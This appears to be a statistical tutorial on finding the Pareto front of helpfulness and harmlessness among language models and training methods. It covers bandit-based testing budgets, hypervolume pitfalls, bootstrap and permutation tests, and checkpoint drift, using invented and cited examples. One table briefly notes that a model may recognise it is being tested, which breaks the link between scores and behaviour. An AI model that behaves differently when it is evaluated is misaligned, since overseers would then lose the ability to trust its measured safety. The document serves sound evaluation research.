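Someone choosing between A, B, C, D and E doesn't need to predict how untrained models would perform, because the list is fixed. Enough testing can show which of the five are on the front. Almost all of that testing is needed to distinguish the closest pair, B and C.

Researchers call this problem Pareto set identification. Each test of a model returns a noisy pair of scores, such as a pass or fail on one ordinary prompt and one harmful prompt. The tester chooses which model to test next, decides when to stop, and names the models on the front. The answer is correct only if it includes every model on the front and no others. A common requirement is a 95% chance that the whole list is correct.

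Suppose the measured scores of models A to E were their true scores. A new test with 400 prompts of each kind and independent errors would find the correct Pareto front only about 47% of the time, mostly because C would often match or beat B on one of the two scores.

### The gap for each model

*Pareto Front Identification from Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2016) showed that the number of tests needed to identify the front depends on the geometry of the true scores. In *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2024) express this as a gap for each model, which is small when it is hard to tell whether the model is on the front.

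We calculate a dominated model's gap by finding each rival's smallest lead over it on any score, then taking the largest of these leads. For example, B leads C by 0.02 on helpfulness and 0.01 on harmlessness, and no other model dominates C, so C's gap is 0.01. The smaller lead counts because C joins the front as soon as it catches up with B on either score.

For a model on the front, the gap is the smallest number that comes out of these comparisons:

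- With another front member, find each model's best lead over the other and take the smaller. A leads B by 0.06 on helpfulness and B leads A by 0.10 on harmlessness, which gives 0.06. If A's lead disappeared, B would dominate A.
- With a dominated model, take that model's best lead over the front member, or zero if it has none, and add its own gap. C has no lead over B and a gap of 0.01, which gives 0.01.

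B's place on the front is therefore fairly safe, but B still needs precise scores because it is the only model that excludes C.

| Model | Gap | What determines it | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | Its helpfulness lead over B | 278 |
| B | 0.01 | Its role in excluding C | 10,000 |
| C | 0.01 | B's harmlessness lead over it | 10,000 |
| D | 0.04 | E's harmlessness lead over it | 625 |
| E | 0.04 | Its harmlessness lead over D | 625 |

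Kone and colleagues measure how hard the whole problem is by the sum of the last column, which is about 21,500 here. B and C account for 93% of the sum. If C weren't on the list, the sum would be about 1,800.

### Why small gaps cost so much

The standard error of a measured gap shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a gap half as large with the same confidence takes four times as many prompts.

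To detect a gap 80% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). If both models answer the same prompts, the number needed is:

n = 7.84 × variance of the paired difference / gap²

By Wang's rule of thumb, that variance is about p(1 − p). At B's scores, detecting the helpfulness gap of 0.02 takes about 2,600 ordinary prompts, and detecting the harmlessness gap of 0.01 takes about 12,500 harmful ones. Even then, the chance of detecting both gaps is only 64%. Raising it to 80% takes about 3,500 ordinary prompts and 16,500 harmful ones.

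Very similar models take fewer prompts to separate. If B and C gave different results on only 5% of prompts, about 1,000 ordinary and 3,900 harmful prompts would be enough for 80% power on each score. It's worth counting the disagreements in the first few hundred prompts before running the rest.

### Eliminating the easy models first

Testing all five models equally spends most of the budget on A, D and E, which are easier to place. Kone and colleagues' method, Empirical Gap Elimination, moves tests to the harder models. One version works like this:

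1. Test every remaining model equally often.
2. Using all the results so far, find the front of the remaining models and calculate their gaps.
3. Remove the model with the largest gap. If it is on the measured front, add it to the answer. Otherwise, reject it.
4. Repeat until one model remains, and add that model to the answer.

The next table shows a budget of 20,000 tests, with each test giving one model an ordinary prompt and a harmful prompt. It assumes that the measured scores match the true ones.

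| Round | Tests per remaining model so far | Model removed | Its gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,243 | A | 0.06 | On the front |
| 2 | 2,804 | E (tied with D) | 0.04 | On the front |
| 3 | 3,738 | D | 0.08 | On the front |
| 4 | 5,607 | C (tied with B) | 0.01 | Rejected |

D's gap grows from 0.04 to 0.08 after the method removes E, the model closest to D. In the last round B and C tie, and the method must remove C first because B dominates it. If the method removed B first, no remaining model would dominate C, and C would be wrongly included in the Pareto front.

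With independent errors, this procedure identifies the right front about 90% of the time, compared with about 86% when each model gets 4,000 tests. The advantage is modest because the list is so short. Kone and colleagues ran simulations based on 20 Covid booster strategies, 206 designs for sorting circuits, and several artificial problems, repeating each 4,000 times. Elimination clearly beat equal testing throughout, especially with many options. A version that removes half of the options in each round did about as well.

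They also prove that the probability of error falls exponentially as the budget grows. However, their formula is far too conservative for setting a budget for A to E. It requires about 11 million tests to guarantee a probability of error below 5%, while a direct calculation with normally distributed errors suggests about 31,000.

*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) uses similar gaps to choose between prompts instead of models. A developer can face a similar problem when finding out which of several system prompts for one model are on the front.

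If a few known features determine the scores, such as the share of safety data in training, testing one model also gives information about the others. *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) shows that the difficulty then depends only on the *h* smallest gaps, where *h* is the number of features. With two features, the sum for A to E would fall by just 7%, because B and C, which have the two smallest gaps, contribute most of it.

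### Choosing a budget or a confidence level

Ranking two models correctly takes fewer prompts than showing that the ranking is correct. If B's true lead on harmlessness is 0.01, B will come out ahead on both scores about 95% of the time with 4,300 shared prompts of each kind. But someone who doesn't know the size of the lead can't tell whether 4,300 prompts were enough.

A fixed-budget method has this limitation because its 90% success rate in the example depends on the true gaps. A fixed-confidence method keeps evaluating the models until the evidence is strong enough to limit the chance of error to, say, 5%, whatever the true scores are. It needs a stricter standard than an ordinary significance test because it checks the results repeatedly. Someone who ran a 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stopped at the first significant result would find a false difference about 19% of the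 time.

Shan and colleagues developed a fixed-confidence version of elimination that works in phases. Each phase is twice as accurate as the previous one, so it needs slightly more than four times as many tests per model. The method removes a model once its measured gap exceeds a threshold, which halves in each phase. If we apply their default settings directly to models A to E and the measured gaps match the true ones, the method removes A, D and E after about 84,000 prompts per score. B and C need about 1.4 million each.

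That is far above the theoretical minimum. crepon, Garivier and Koolen (2024), in *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits*, consider every set of true scores that would give a different front, since a reliable method has to rule out all of them. In the closest such case, C has caught up with B on harmlessness. If B and C each get n independent tests, the evidence against that case is:

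n × gap² / (4 × variance of one score)

For 95% confidence, this evidence has to reach 2.65 on average. With normal errors and a variance of 0.16, any method that guarantees this confidence therefore needs at least 34,000 tests in total, on average. Much of the difference between this minimum and the number of tests Shan and colleagues' rule uses arises because the rule is cautious. It allows for the largest variance a pass rate can have and for errors in every phase. In their simulations, the rule never identified a wrong front, although it was set to allow an error rate of 5%.

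Posterior sampling is another way to decide when to stop testing. The method in *Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling* (Kone, Jourdan and Kaufmann, 2024) draws many possible sets of true scores that fit the results so far. Testing stops if every draw gives the same front. Otherwise, a draw with a different front helps choose which model to test next. The method spreads its draws more widely than the posterior to avoid stopping too soon. Even with ordinary posterior draws, about half would give a different front for models A to E after 400 prompts, so testing would continue.

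As the allowed error approaches zero, the method's average number of tests approaches the theoretical minimum, which elimination methods don't achieve. This result is less useful at an allowed error of 5%, because the proof doesn't give a specific number of tests there. In the researchers' experiments, however, the method used fewer samples and less computation than the methods it was compared with.

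A team that might lose its grading budget at any moment could use an anytime method, such as the one in *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026). The method updates its estimate of which models are on the Pareto front after every observation, and it doesn't require a budget or stopping rule to be set in advance.

### Adding a safety floor

A model that refuses everything can be on the front, so developers may also want a minimum score. *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) presents a method, e-cAPE, for finding the front among only the options that meet such requirements. The method also identifies whether each rejected option misses a requirement or is dominated by another option that meets them all.

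A harmlessness floor can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. With a floor of 0.85, A, B and C all fail by at least 0.05, so there is no need to compare B with C. The hardest remaining question is whether D, at 0.88, really passes. By the earlier power calculation, answering it takes about 920 harmful prompts instead of 12,500.

A floor close to a model's true score can instead increase the number of evaluations needed. If the floor were 0.785, C would pass by only 0.005, and showing this would take about 52,000 harmful prompts. The obvious two-stage procedure, which finds the models that pass and then finds their front, would need those prompts. e-cAPE could reject C because B dominates it, without deciding whether C passes. But if the floor were exactly 0.80, no amount of testing could reliably show whether B passes, and the front would depend on whether it does.

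At each step, e-cAPE tests the option with the least certain status and the rival that seems closest to dominating it. It stops once it can classify every option confidently. Kone and colleagues simulated a trial of four doses of an arthritis drug and a placebo, with floors of 40% for both effectiveness and safety. The 75 mg dose was close to a floor, but the 150 mg dose dominated it. Across 500 runs, e-cAPE needed fewer samples on average than the two-stage procedure. The error rate was negligible, even though the researchers used narrower confidence intervals than their theory requires.

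### Accepting near-equal models

A developer may not care whether the answer includes C, which is almost as good as B. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) formalizes this with a tolerance ε. A model is acceptable unless another model beats it by at least ε on every score. With ε = 0.03, an answer can include C or leave it out.

The paper's rule removes a model only if the lower ends of a rival's intervals exceed the upper ends of that model's intervals by at least ε/2 on every score. If all the intervals contain the true scores, the rule never removes a true front member. To remove every unacceptable model, the intervals must also be narrow, and a half-width of ε/8 is enough. Without the extra ε/2, the intervals could be twice as wide, which would take a quarter of the prompts, and the rule would still keep every front member. It would, however, remove more of the near-equal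 models.

In a direct paired comparison, detecting a gap of 0.03 takes about 1,200 ordinary and 1,400 harmful prompts, so the tolerance cuts the larger prompt count by a factor of nine. The developer should choose the tolerance based on which differences matter in use. If a service receives 10 million harmful requests, a difference of one percentage point in harmlessness means 100,000 more unsafe answers. It may make sense to tolerate a larger difference in helpfulness than in harmlessness.

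Finding only part of the front also takes fewer tests. Kone and colleagues' elimination method can stop once it has found a chosen number of front members. With a limit of three and the same schedule, it would return A, E and D after about 16,300 tests and never have to separate B from C. However, it returns the models that are easiest to classify, which may not include the one the developer would choose. Here it would leave out B, the only model on the front with at least 0.80 on both scores.

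*Few-for-Many Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of options that includes a good one for every score. With a limit of two models, the best set is A, the most helpful, and E, the most harmless. Again, B and C don't matter. A two-model set suits a service that can reliably send ordinary prompts to A and harmful ones to E, but not a company that will release a single model.

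### Do language-model tests meet the assumptions?

The theory usually assumes that each test is a new independent draw, but the supply of harmful prompts is limited. Chang and colleagues used 3,212, about a quarter of the 12,500 needed for B and C. With five wordings of each request, as in the earlier example, the number needed would rise to 37,500. Repeating the same prompts shows which models are on the front only for those prompts.

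Shan and colleagues' experiments on real data have this limitation. They used three collections of human votes between pairs of models and scored each model by its average win rate against the others. The algorithm drew 86.8 million results from a collection of 73,135 records, using each record about 1,200 times on average. It drew 124 million from a smaller collection of 4,305 records. It always recovered the front that the researchers had already found by averaging the collection's records. Equal testing with the same stopping rule took 4 to 17 times as many draws. The experiments therefore show that elimination is more efficient, but not that the collections contain enough votes to identify the front among all users.

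The front also depended on how ties were counted, a choice the 95% guarantee doesn't cover. In 27.5% of the votes in the largest collection, voters chose a tie or judged both answers bad. Leaving these votes out gave a front of three models, while counting each as half a win for both models added a fourth.

Testing the models on the same prompts breaks the assumption that their errors are independent, but it usually helps compare them. Methods that build a separate interval for each score can remain valid, but they gain nothing from the shared prompts. To benefit, the developer has to build intervals for the differences between the models' scores.

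Correlation between the safety and capability scores matters when a judge grades the same answers for both. Crepon and colleagues assume that the scores are independent, while the posterior-sampling method allows for correlation of a known size. Xue and colleagues' elimination method allows any correlation because it checks each score separately.

A stopping rule can't correct a biased judge. If the judge's scores are biased towards B over C, more prompts only increase statistical confidence in the wrong front.

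All these methods compare fixed models. Finding out which training recipes are on the front requires a new training run for each sample. The earlier estimate of 50 runs per recipe for a gap of 0.02 rises to about 200 for a gap of 0.01.

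## When is one method's Pareto front better than another's?

Each training method can usually produce several models with different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, so choosing between two methods means comparing two sets of models. The choice is easy if, for every model from method Q, method P has one that scores at least as well on both measures, and the reverse isn't true. Anyone who cares only about these scores can then ignore Q. But Li and Yao (2017) note in *Dominance Move* that, in practice, neither set usually dominates the other in this way.

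Two methods' fronts can cross, as in this invented example. Method P yields two models, with helpfulness and safety scores of (0.92, 0.62) and (0.62, 0.92), and method Q yields one, at (0.80, 0.80). P has the most helpful model and the safest one, while Q has the best compromise.

### What a hypervolume difference hides

The usual tie-breaker is hypervolume, and here the winner depends on the reference point:

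| Reference point | Reason for choosing it | Hypervolume of P | Hypervolume of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Lowest possible scores | 0.7564 | 0.6400 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | Same as in earlier examples | 0.0864 | 0.0900 |
| (0.59, 0.59) | Slightly below the worst scores | 0.0189 | 0.0441 |

P's area is 18% larger than Q's in the top row, but Q's is more than twice P's in the bottom row. Both rows follow published conventions for placing the reference point. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) puts it at zero for accuracy scores because accuracy can't be lower. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts it a tenth of the range below the lowest score on each axis in a baseline set.

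Whenever two fronts cross, someone who picks the reference point after seeing the results can make either method win by placing it just below a model that the other method can't match. Models that don't exceed the reference point on both measures add nothing to the hypervolume, so P's hypervolume is zero at (0.79, 0.79) and Q's is zero at (0.60, 0.90). If P's front were at least as good as Q's everywhere, no reference point could put Q ahead, so a reversal proves that the measured fronts cross.

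*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets the reference point slightly below the worst scores on the front that a random search finds, so that weak algorithms don't all score zero. For language models, the lowest scores users would accept seem a better choice, as long as the developer writes them down before seeing the fronts.

Percentage gains in hypervolume are just as unreliable. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports hypervolumes of 129.16 and 108.95 for two methods on a helpfulness-harmlessness task, an 18.5% improvement, without an interval. These areas are calculated from reward-model scores, which have no natural zero, and moving the reference point far enough away would shrink the percentage to almost nothing.

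The ranking can also depend on the scale of the axes. Multiplying every harmlessness score by ten multiplies both areas by ten and doesn't change the ranking, but a nonlinear scale can. Suppose the developer measures harmlessness by how many times the unsafe-answer rate has been halved, so that going from 20% unsafe to 10% is worth as much as going from 10% to 5%. With the reference point still at 0.5 on both scores, P now has the larger area, 0.436 to 0.397. This scale gives more credit to P's very safe model, which is reasonable for a service that receives millions of harmful requests.

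Methods that contribute more models also have an advantage. An extra model can never reduce the hypervolume, and noise increases the advantage. The ten identical models described earlier had an average measured hypervolume of 0.109. Three such models would average 0.100, so a method that contributed ten would lead by 9% even though the models are all identical. Both methods should get the same number of models and the same amount of tuning.

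Some measures need no reference point but still involve a judgement about what counts. The additive ε indicator is the smallest amount one method would have to add to both scores of all its models to match the other method's front. P would need 0.18 and Q only 0.12, which favours Q. Li and Yao object that this number depends on a single model from each set. Their alternative, the dominance move, is the smallest total distance one method's models would have to move to match the other's. P's models would have to move a total of 0.18, while Q's only model would have to move a total of 0.24, to (0.92, 0.92), which favours P.

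### Resampling runs, prompts and answers

Whatever the measure, the difference needs an interval that covers both training and evaluation. The developer can get one by repeating the whole comparison on resampled data:

1. For each method, draw as many training runs as it has, at random and with replacement. Keep all the models from a run together.
2. Draw 400 ordinary and 400 harmful prompts with replacement, keeping different wordings of one request together. Use the same draw for every run of both methods.
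3. For each run and prompt, draw from the recorded answers with replacement.
4. Recalculate the scores, rebuild each run's front, and average the hypervolumes for each method. Record P's average minus Q's.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval.

If a method needs five training runs to produce five dots, those five count as one run in step 1. If both methods fine-tune the same pretrained models, the developer should draw the pretrained models once and use that draw for both methods.

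Sharing the prompts in step 2 cancels out their common difficulty. Step 3 has no effect when there is only one answer per prompt. With several answers per prompt, it makes the interval a little too wide, because the differences between prompts already include some of the randomness in the answers.

Having few runs is a bigger problem. With three runs, resampling captures on average only two thirds of the variance between them. Counting some of the evaluation noise more than once happens to offset most of this shortfall. In the earlier example of two recipes with three runs each, where the error of the gap in one score was 0.027, the procedure would give about 0.026. But the interval also leaves out the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only three runs, and including it would make the interval wider by nearly half.

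### Why near-ties break the bootstrap

This kind of resampling, the bootstrap, works well for averages. But fronts depend on which model scores highest, and the maximum of two scores has a kink where they tie. Raising one score there raises the maximum, but lowering it leaves the maximum unchanged. Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, prove that when the estimates have normally distributed errors in large samples, the ordinary bootstrap is valid only if the function has no kink at the true values. Hypervolume has a kink wherever two models on the front tie.

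Suppose two models are equally safe. The higher measured score is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. The bootstrap draws new data around the measured scores, which already differ by luck, so it adds a second layer of noise. With both layers, the higher score averages 0.80 standard errors above the truth (0.56 × √2), so the bootstrap shows a rise of only 0.23. A developer who subtracted that rise would remove 41% of the bias. More prompts would shrink the standard error, but the correction would still remove only 41% of the bias.

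An interval taken directly from the resampled scores is even worse, because its centre lies above a measured score that is already too high. Much of this upward bias cancels when we compare two methods whose fronts are equally crowded, but not when P's models are far apart and Q's are ten nearly identical checkpoints.

One remedy is to draw fewer prompts than the developer has, say 50 out of 400, and scale the result down by √(50/400). Statisticians call this the m-out-of-n bootstrap, or subsampling if the draws are without replacement. The extra noise drowns out the lucky differences between tied models, but it also drowns out real ones. This table shows how far the best measured score lies above the best true score, and what each method estimates on average, all in standard errors:

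| True gap between two models | Actual excess | Ordinary bootstrap | 50 of 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The smaller draw is better when the models are exactly tied and much worse when the gap is moderate, and the developer doesn't know which applies. Romano and Shaikh (2012) explain in *On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap* that subsampling is reliable across a range of cases only if the statistic behaves the same way at both sample sizes. That condition can fail here, because two models can look tied on 50 prompts but clearly different on 400. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) describes the same difficulty near a boundary. Berman and colleagues found that small draws over-corrected in their simulations, and they found no established theory for choosing the size of the draw.

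Fang and Santos instead repair the bootstrap by estimating how the function changes as its inputs move in each direction. For two scores, this can mean treating the models as tied whenever their measured gap is below a threshold, which the developer again has to choose. Berman and colleagues use a similar threshold only to decide how strict a test should be. The coverage of their intervals stayed close to 95% even for pass-or-fail results, but the intervals are for the highest of several averages, not a hypervolume.

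The developer can avoid the kink by using fresh prompts. The first prompts are used to pick the models and the strip of the hypervolume whose height each model sets, and the developer keeps those choices when scoring the new answers. The formula for the area is then smooth, so the bootstrap works again given enough prompts and runs. However, any model chosen by mistake stays in the formula.

### Shuffling whole runs

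A permutation test does not require a smooth function or a normal distribution. If P and Q produced fronts with the same distribution, the runs' method names would be arbitrary. The developer therefore reassigns the names in every possible way and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

With three independent runs per method, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs are labeled P. Swapping the P and Q labels gives a difference of the same size, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The test therefore can't reach the 5% level, even if all three of P's fronts beat all three of Q's.

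The count is different if the runs come in pairs, for example when both methods fine-tune the same pretrained models. The developer may then only swap names within a pair:

| Runs per method | Assignments, independent runs | Smallest p-value | Assignments, paired runs | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.063 |
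| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |

Pairing can still be worthwhile because it removes differences between pretrained models, but it takes at least six pairs to reach the 5% level.

With four independent runs per method, the p-value reaches its minimum of 0.029 only if the methods separate completely, meaning every run of one has a higher hypervolume than every run of the other. Otherwise it is at least 0.057. If hypervolumes are normally distributed and the methods' true means differ by two run-to-run standard deviations, which is a large effect, complete separation happens about 49% of the time.

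Checkpoints from the same run count as only one observation of the run effect, so shuffling individual models instead of whole runs can produce p-values that are too small. With three runs of five checkpoints each, each method has 15 models, and there are about 155 million ways to split the 30 models between the two methods, which makes tiny p-values possible.

The prompts stay fixed during the shuffling, so a significant result shows only that the methods differ on those prompts. If the prompts happen to suit P, they will help all of P's runs. Resampling the prompts, as in the earlier procedure, accounts for the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

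### Finding where each method wins

If method P is better at both ends of the front and method Q is better in the middle, a test based on hypervolume may find no difference even though the methods are very different. Fonseca and colleagues point out that no finite list of single-number measures can fully describe a front in practice. They compare attainment functions instead. For each pair of targets, they take the share of P's runs that meet both targets and subtract the share of Q's runs that do.

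Suppose four runs of each method all land close to the scores in the example. All of Q's runs and none of P's might meet (0.78, 0.78), a difference of −100 percentage points. At (0.60, 0.88) the difference might be +100, and at (0.60, 0.60) it would be zero because every run meets both targets. *Graphical Visualizations for Multi-Objective Optimization* (López-Ibáñez, 2025) documents the mooplot software, which shades the differences in favour of each method in a separate panel. The software also draws the best and worst surfaces over all the runs, and any difference must lie between them.

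A plot like this covers hundreds of targets, and some will show a large difference by chance. To correct for this, Fonseca and colleagues record the largest difference anywhere on the plot for each reassignment of the runs. They use the 95th percentile of those maxima as the critical value and mark only targets whose observed difference exceeds it. If the methods are the same, the chance of marking any target is then at most about 5%.

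Correcting for the search over targets can raise the p-value substantially. In one comparison of two genetic algorithms, with 21 runs each, the attainment shares at one target differed by 57 percentage points, or 12 runs. The p-value would have been about 0.0005 or less if that target had been chosen in advance, but it was 0.091 after the correction. A second test, of how often a single run meets both targets in a pair, did find a difference, with a p-value of 0.016. In another comparison, with 25 runs per method, the largest difference was 68 points and the p-value was 0.004.

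Paquete and Stützle (2009) suggest first checking whether one method's fronts beat the other's. If that gives no clear answer, they test whether the attainment functions differ, and they plot the differences only if the test finds any. The free program in *Attainment Function Tools* runs these tests by random reassignment.

Naming a few targets beforehand requires fewer runs than searching the whole plot. With five targets, the comparison at each one needs a p-value of 0.01 or less, which is possible with five independent runs per method but not with four.

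Mooplot also lets a user give more weight in the hypervolume to regions where the differences favour one method. This is useful for telling a tuning program what the user prefers. Using the weighted hypervolume to test the methods on the same runs would be circular, because the user chose the regions where that method already did better.

### One number or a fixed level of helpfulness

A simpler report gives the best harmlessness available at a stated minimum level of helpfulness:

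| Minimum helpfulness | Best harmlessness from P | Best harmlessness from Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | None |

Hypervolume adds up these harmlessness values, measured from the reference point, over every level of helpfulness, so P's 12-point lead at 0.60 can offset its 18-point deficit at 0.80. Hypervolume suits a research group deciding which method to develop before it knows who will use the models, if every requirement between the reference point and perfect scores is about equally likely.

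A company whose product needs a helpfulness of 0.80 should ignore the hypervolume and choose Q. Someone setting a harmlessness floor needs the table reversed to show the best helpfulness at each level of harmlessness, so they can see how much helpfulness they would lose by setting the floor. If they fix the level before seeing the results, they don't need to correct for searching across levels.

The weakness of a fixed level is that a single answer can determine whether a method has a qualifying model. If Q's model had answered one fewer of the 400 ordinary prompts usefully, it would have scored 0.7975, and Q would have had no model at the 0.80 level. The bootstrap is even less reliable at a jump like this than at a kink. It is safer to report both scores of each method's chosen model on fresh prompts, with intervals, so that readers can see when a model only narrowly misses the helpfulness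 level.

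## What breaks when models, training signals and tests change over time?

The comparisons so far used one fixed test and treated a method's runs as draws from one fixed distribution. In practice, a model's scores change during training, developers retrain reward models and add new training stages, and evaluation teams replace judges and prompts. Statisticians call this non-stationarity, which means later observations come from a different distribution than earlier ones.

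Each kind of change breaks a different assumption:

| What changes | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Harmlessness rises and then falls during training | Checkpoints are independent draws from one distribution |
| The training signal | Developers retrain the reward model on the model's own answers | The reward's errors stay the same, whatever the model does |
| The test | A new judge grades the answers, or the model recognises the test | Equal scores mean equal behaviour |

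### Twenty checkpoints are not twenty repeats

Suppose a training run has levelled off, so that its harmlessness only fluctuates around a fixed average. The simplest description of such fluctuations is the first-order autoregressive model, in which each checkpoint keeps a share r of the previous checkpoint's deviation and adds a random shock:

score − average = r × (previous score − average) + shock

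Here r is also the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints. In a long series, n checkpoints estimate the average about as precisely as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, twenty checkpoints therefore carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The formula is a little harsh on short series, and the exact calculation for twenty checkpoints gives 2.8:

| Correlation between neighbours | Long-series formula | Exact value for 20 checkpoints |
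|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

If the checkpoints' scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their average is 0.018. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.007, and the resulting 95% interval would contain the run's true average only about 54% of the time.

Saving checkpoints more often barely helps. If the developer saves forty over the same stretch of training, the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints rises to 0.89, and the equivalent number of independent checkpoints rises only from 2.85 to 2.86.

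This assumes that the run has levelled off. If harmlessness is still falling steadily from 0.90 to 0.70, the average of 0.80 describes only the middle of the run, and estimating it more precisely would not make it more useful.

### A front that can only grow

Developers often pool all the checkpoints from a run and draw the front of everything found so far. A new checkpoint can extend this best-so-far front or leave it alone, but it can't make it smaller. Here is an invented run, with hypervolumes measured from (0.5, 0.5):

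| Step | Scores | Hypervolume of this checkpoint | Hypervolume of the best-so-far front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (0.78, 0.90) | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 2,000 | (0.84, 0.86) | 0.122 | 0.134 |
| 3,000 | (0.88, 0.80) | 0.114 | 0.146 |
| 4,000 | (0.86, 0.74) | 0.086 | 0.146 |

Between steps 3,000 and 4,000, the model got worse on both scores, but the best-so-far front didn't move. That front is right for a developer who has kept every checkpoint and can release any of them, but not for one who will continue training from the latest checkpoint or for users who get whichever version is current.

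Noise also makes the best-so-far front grow when the checkpoints aren't improving. Ten equally good checkpoints with independent errors are like the ten identical models described earlier, so after a run has stopped improving, its hypervolume can still appear to grow by a fifth.

OLMo 3 shows a real regression of the kind that this front hides. It is a family of open models whose developers also publish the intermediate training stages. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested two branches that start from the same 7B base model: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Both branches go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. These are the shares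 of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer:

| Stage | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Both branches ended up far safer than the base model, but Instruct was safest after the first stage. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but Instruct's rate stayed higher than it was before DPO.

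Instruct's unsafe rate on AILuminate clearly rose, by five points, which is nearly five standard errors with 1,200 prompts. The same judge graded every stage, so a change of judge can't explain the rise. On SORRY-Bench, 440 prompts are too few to distinguish 3.0% from 3.9%.

A best-so-far front through the Instruct stages would keep the fine-tuned checkpoint, which has a harmlessness of 0.952 on AILuminate, and wouldn't show that the final model scores 0.902. The unsafe rates alone can't show whether the model moved along the front by becoming more helpful or lost safety without becoming more helpful. To tell the difference, a developer needs both helpfulness and harmlessness scores at every stage.

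### Good checkpoints early, late and by luck

*Value Alignment Tax* looks for the best checkpoints within a training run. It trains a Qwen model to give less weight to power as a value, then plots the gain on that target against the "tax", a measure of how much the model's other values move together. In the DPO run, three of the six checkpoints are on the Pareto front, at steps 40, 120 and 240. In the supervised fine-tuning run, the checkpoints at steps 120 and 280 are on the front. The last checkpoint, at step 348, is on neither.

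The paper concludes that efficient checkpoints appear throughout training, not just at the end, which is a good reason to test more than the final one. But the pattern may be mostly noise. If a run's six checkpoints were equally good and had independent errors on both axes, an average of 2.45 would be on the front, and these two runs have three and two. Under the same assumptions, the last checkpoint would miss the front in both runs 35% of the time. The DPO checkpoints at steps 120 and 240 differ by only 0.005 on each axis, which is less than the tax's standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 in the paper's prompting experiments.

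*APEX* (2026) tracks a whole front during training. It trains an image generator on four rewards, including legible text and visual appeal, and changes their weights during the run. It then pools ten checkpoints from each run and calculates the hypervolume of their front. APEX finishes with 3.2 times the hypervolume of a run with equal, fixed weights.

The fixed-weight run's hypervolume grows more slowly late in training, which the paper takes as a sign that the model has hit a ceiling. A best-so-far hypervolume would also flatten if the model were getting worse, but the separate reward curves support the paper's explanation. Text accuracy levels off near 0.88, and the visual score stays at about 0.54.

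The paper also reports a ratio of 10.9 for the final checkpoints alone. Most of the difference between 10.9 and 3.2 comes from using a different reference point rather than from pooling checkpoints. The final checkpoints' published scores give a ratio of about 2.3 with the reference point used for the ten checkpoints. Each method was run only once, so none of these ratios accounts for variation between seeds.

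The winner's curse is also a risk when developers choose a checkpoint and report its score on the same test. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used the same 32 household tasks for both, with a simulated robot. Training raised the number of tasks the robot completed safely from 1 to 9, while the number completed, safely or not, fell from 21 to 19.

Judging by their settings, Lee and colleagues probably saved up to about a dozen checkpoints. If a dozen equally good checkpoints each completed a quarter of the tasks safely on average, with independent errors, the highest-scoring one would complete about four more tasks than that average. Checkpoints from one run are correlated, so the real excess is probably smaller. The untrained robot had no checkpoints to choose between, so picking the best checkpoint inflates the measured gain over it. This bias affects the comparison with imitation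 training less, because they chose that model's checkpoint in the same way, but the lead there is only two tasks.

Selection on the 32 tasks is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. On two larger sets of altered tasks, safe completion rose from 5% to 36% and from 5% to 47%. However, some tasks in those sets are probably altered versions of training tasks, since only 83 of the benchmark's 161 tasks were held out from training.

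### When the training signal moves

In the simplest case, developers replace the training signal between stages. Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts. The rate was 10.3% for the model trained on instruction following and 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. A trend fitted to one stage could therefore predict the wrong direction of change for the next.

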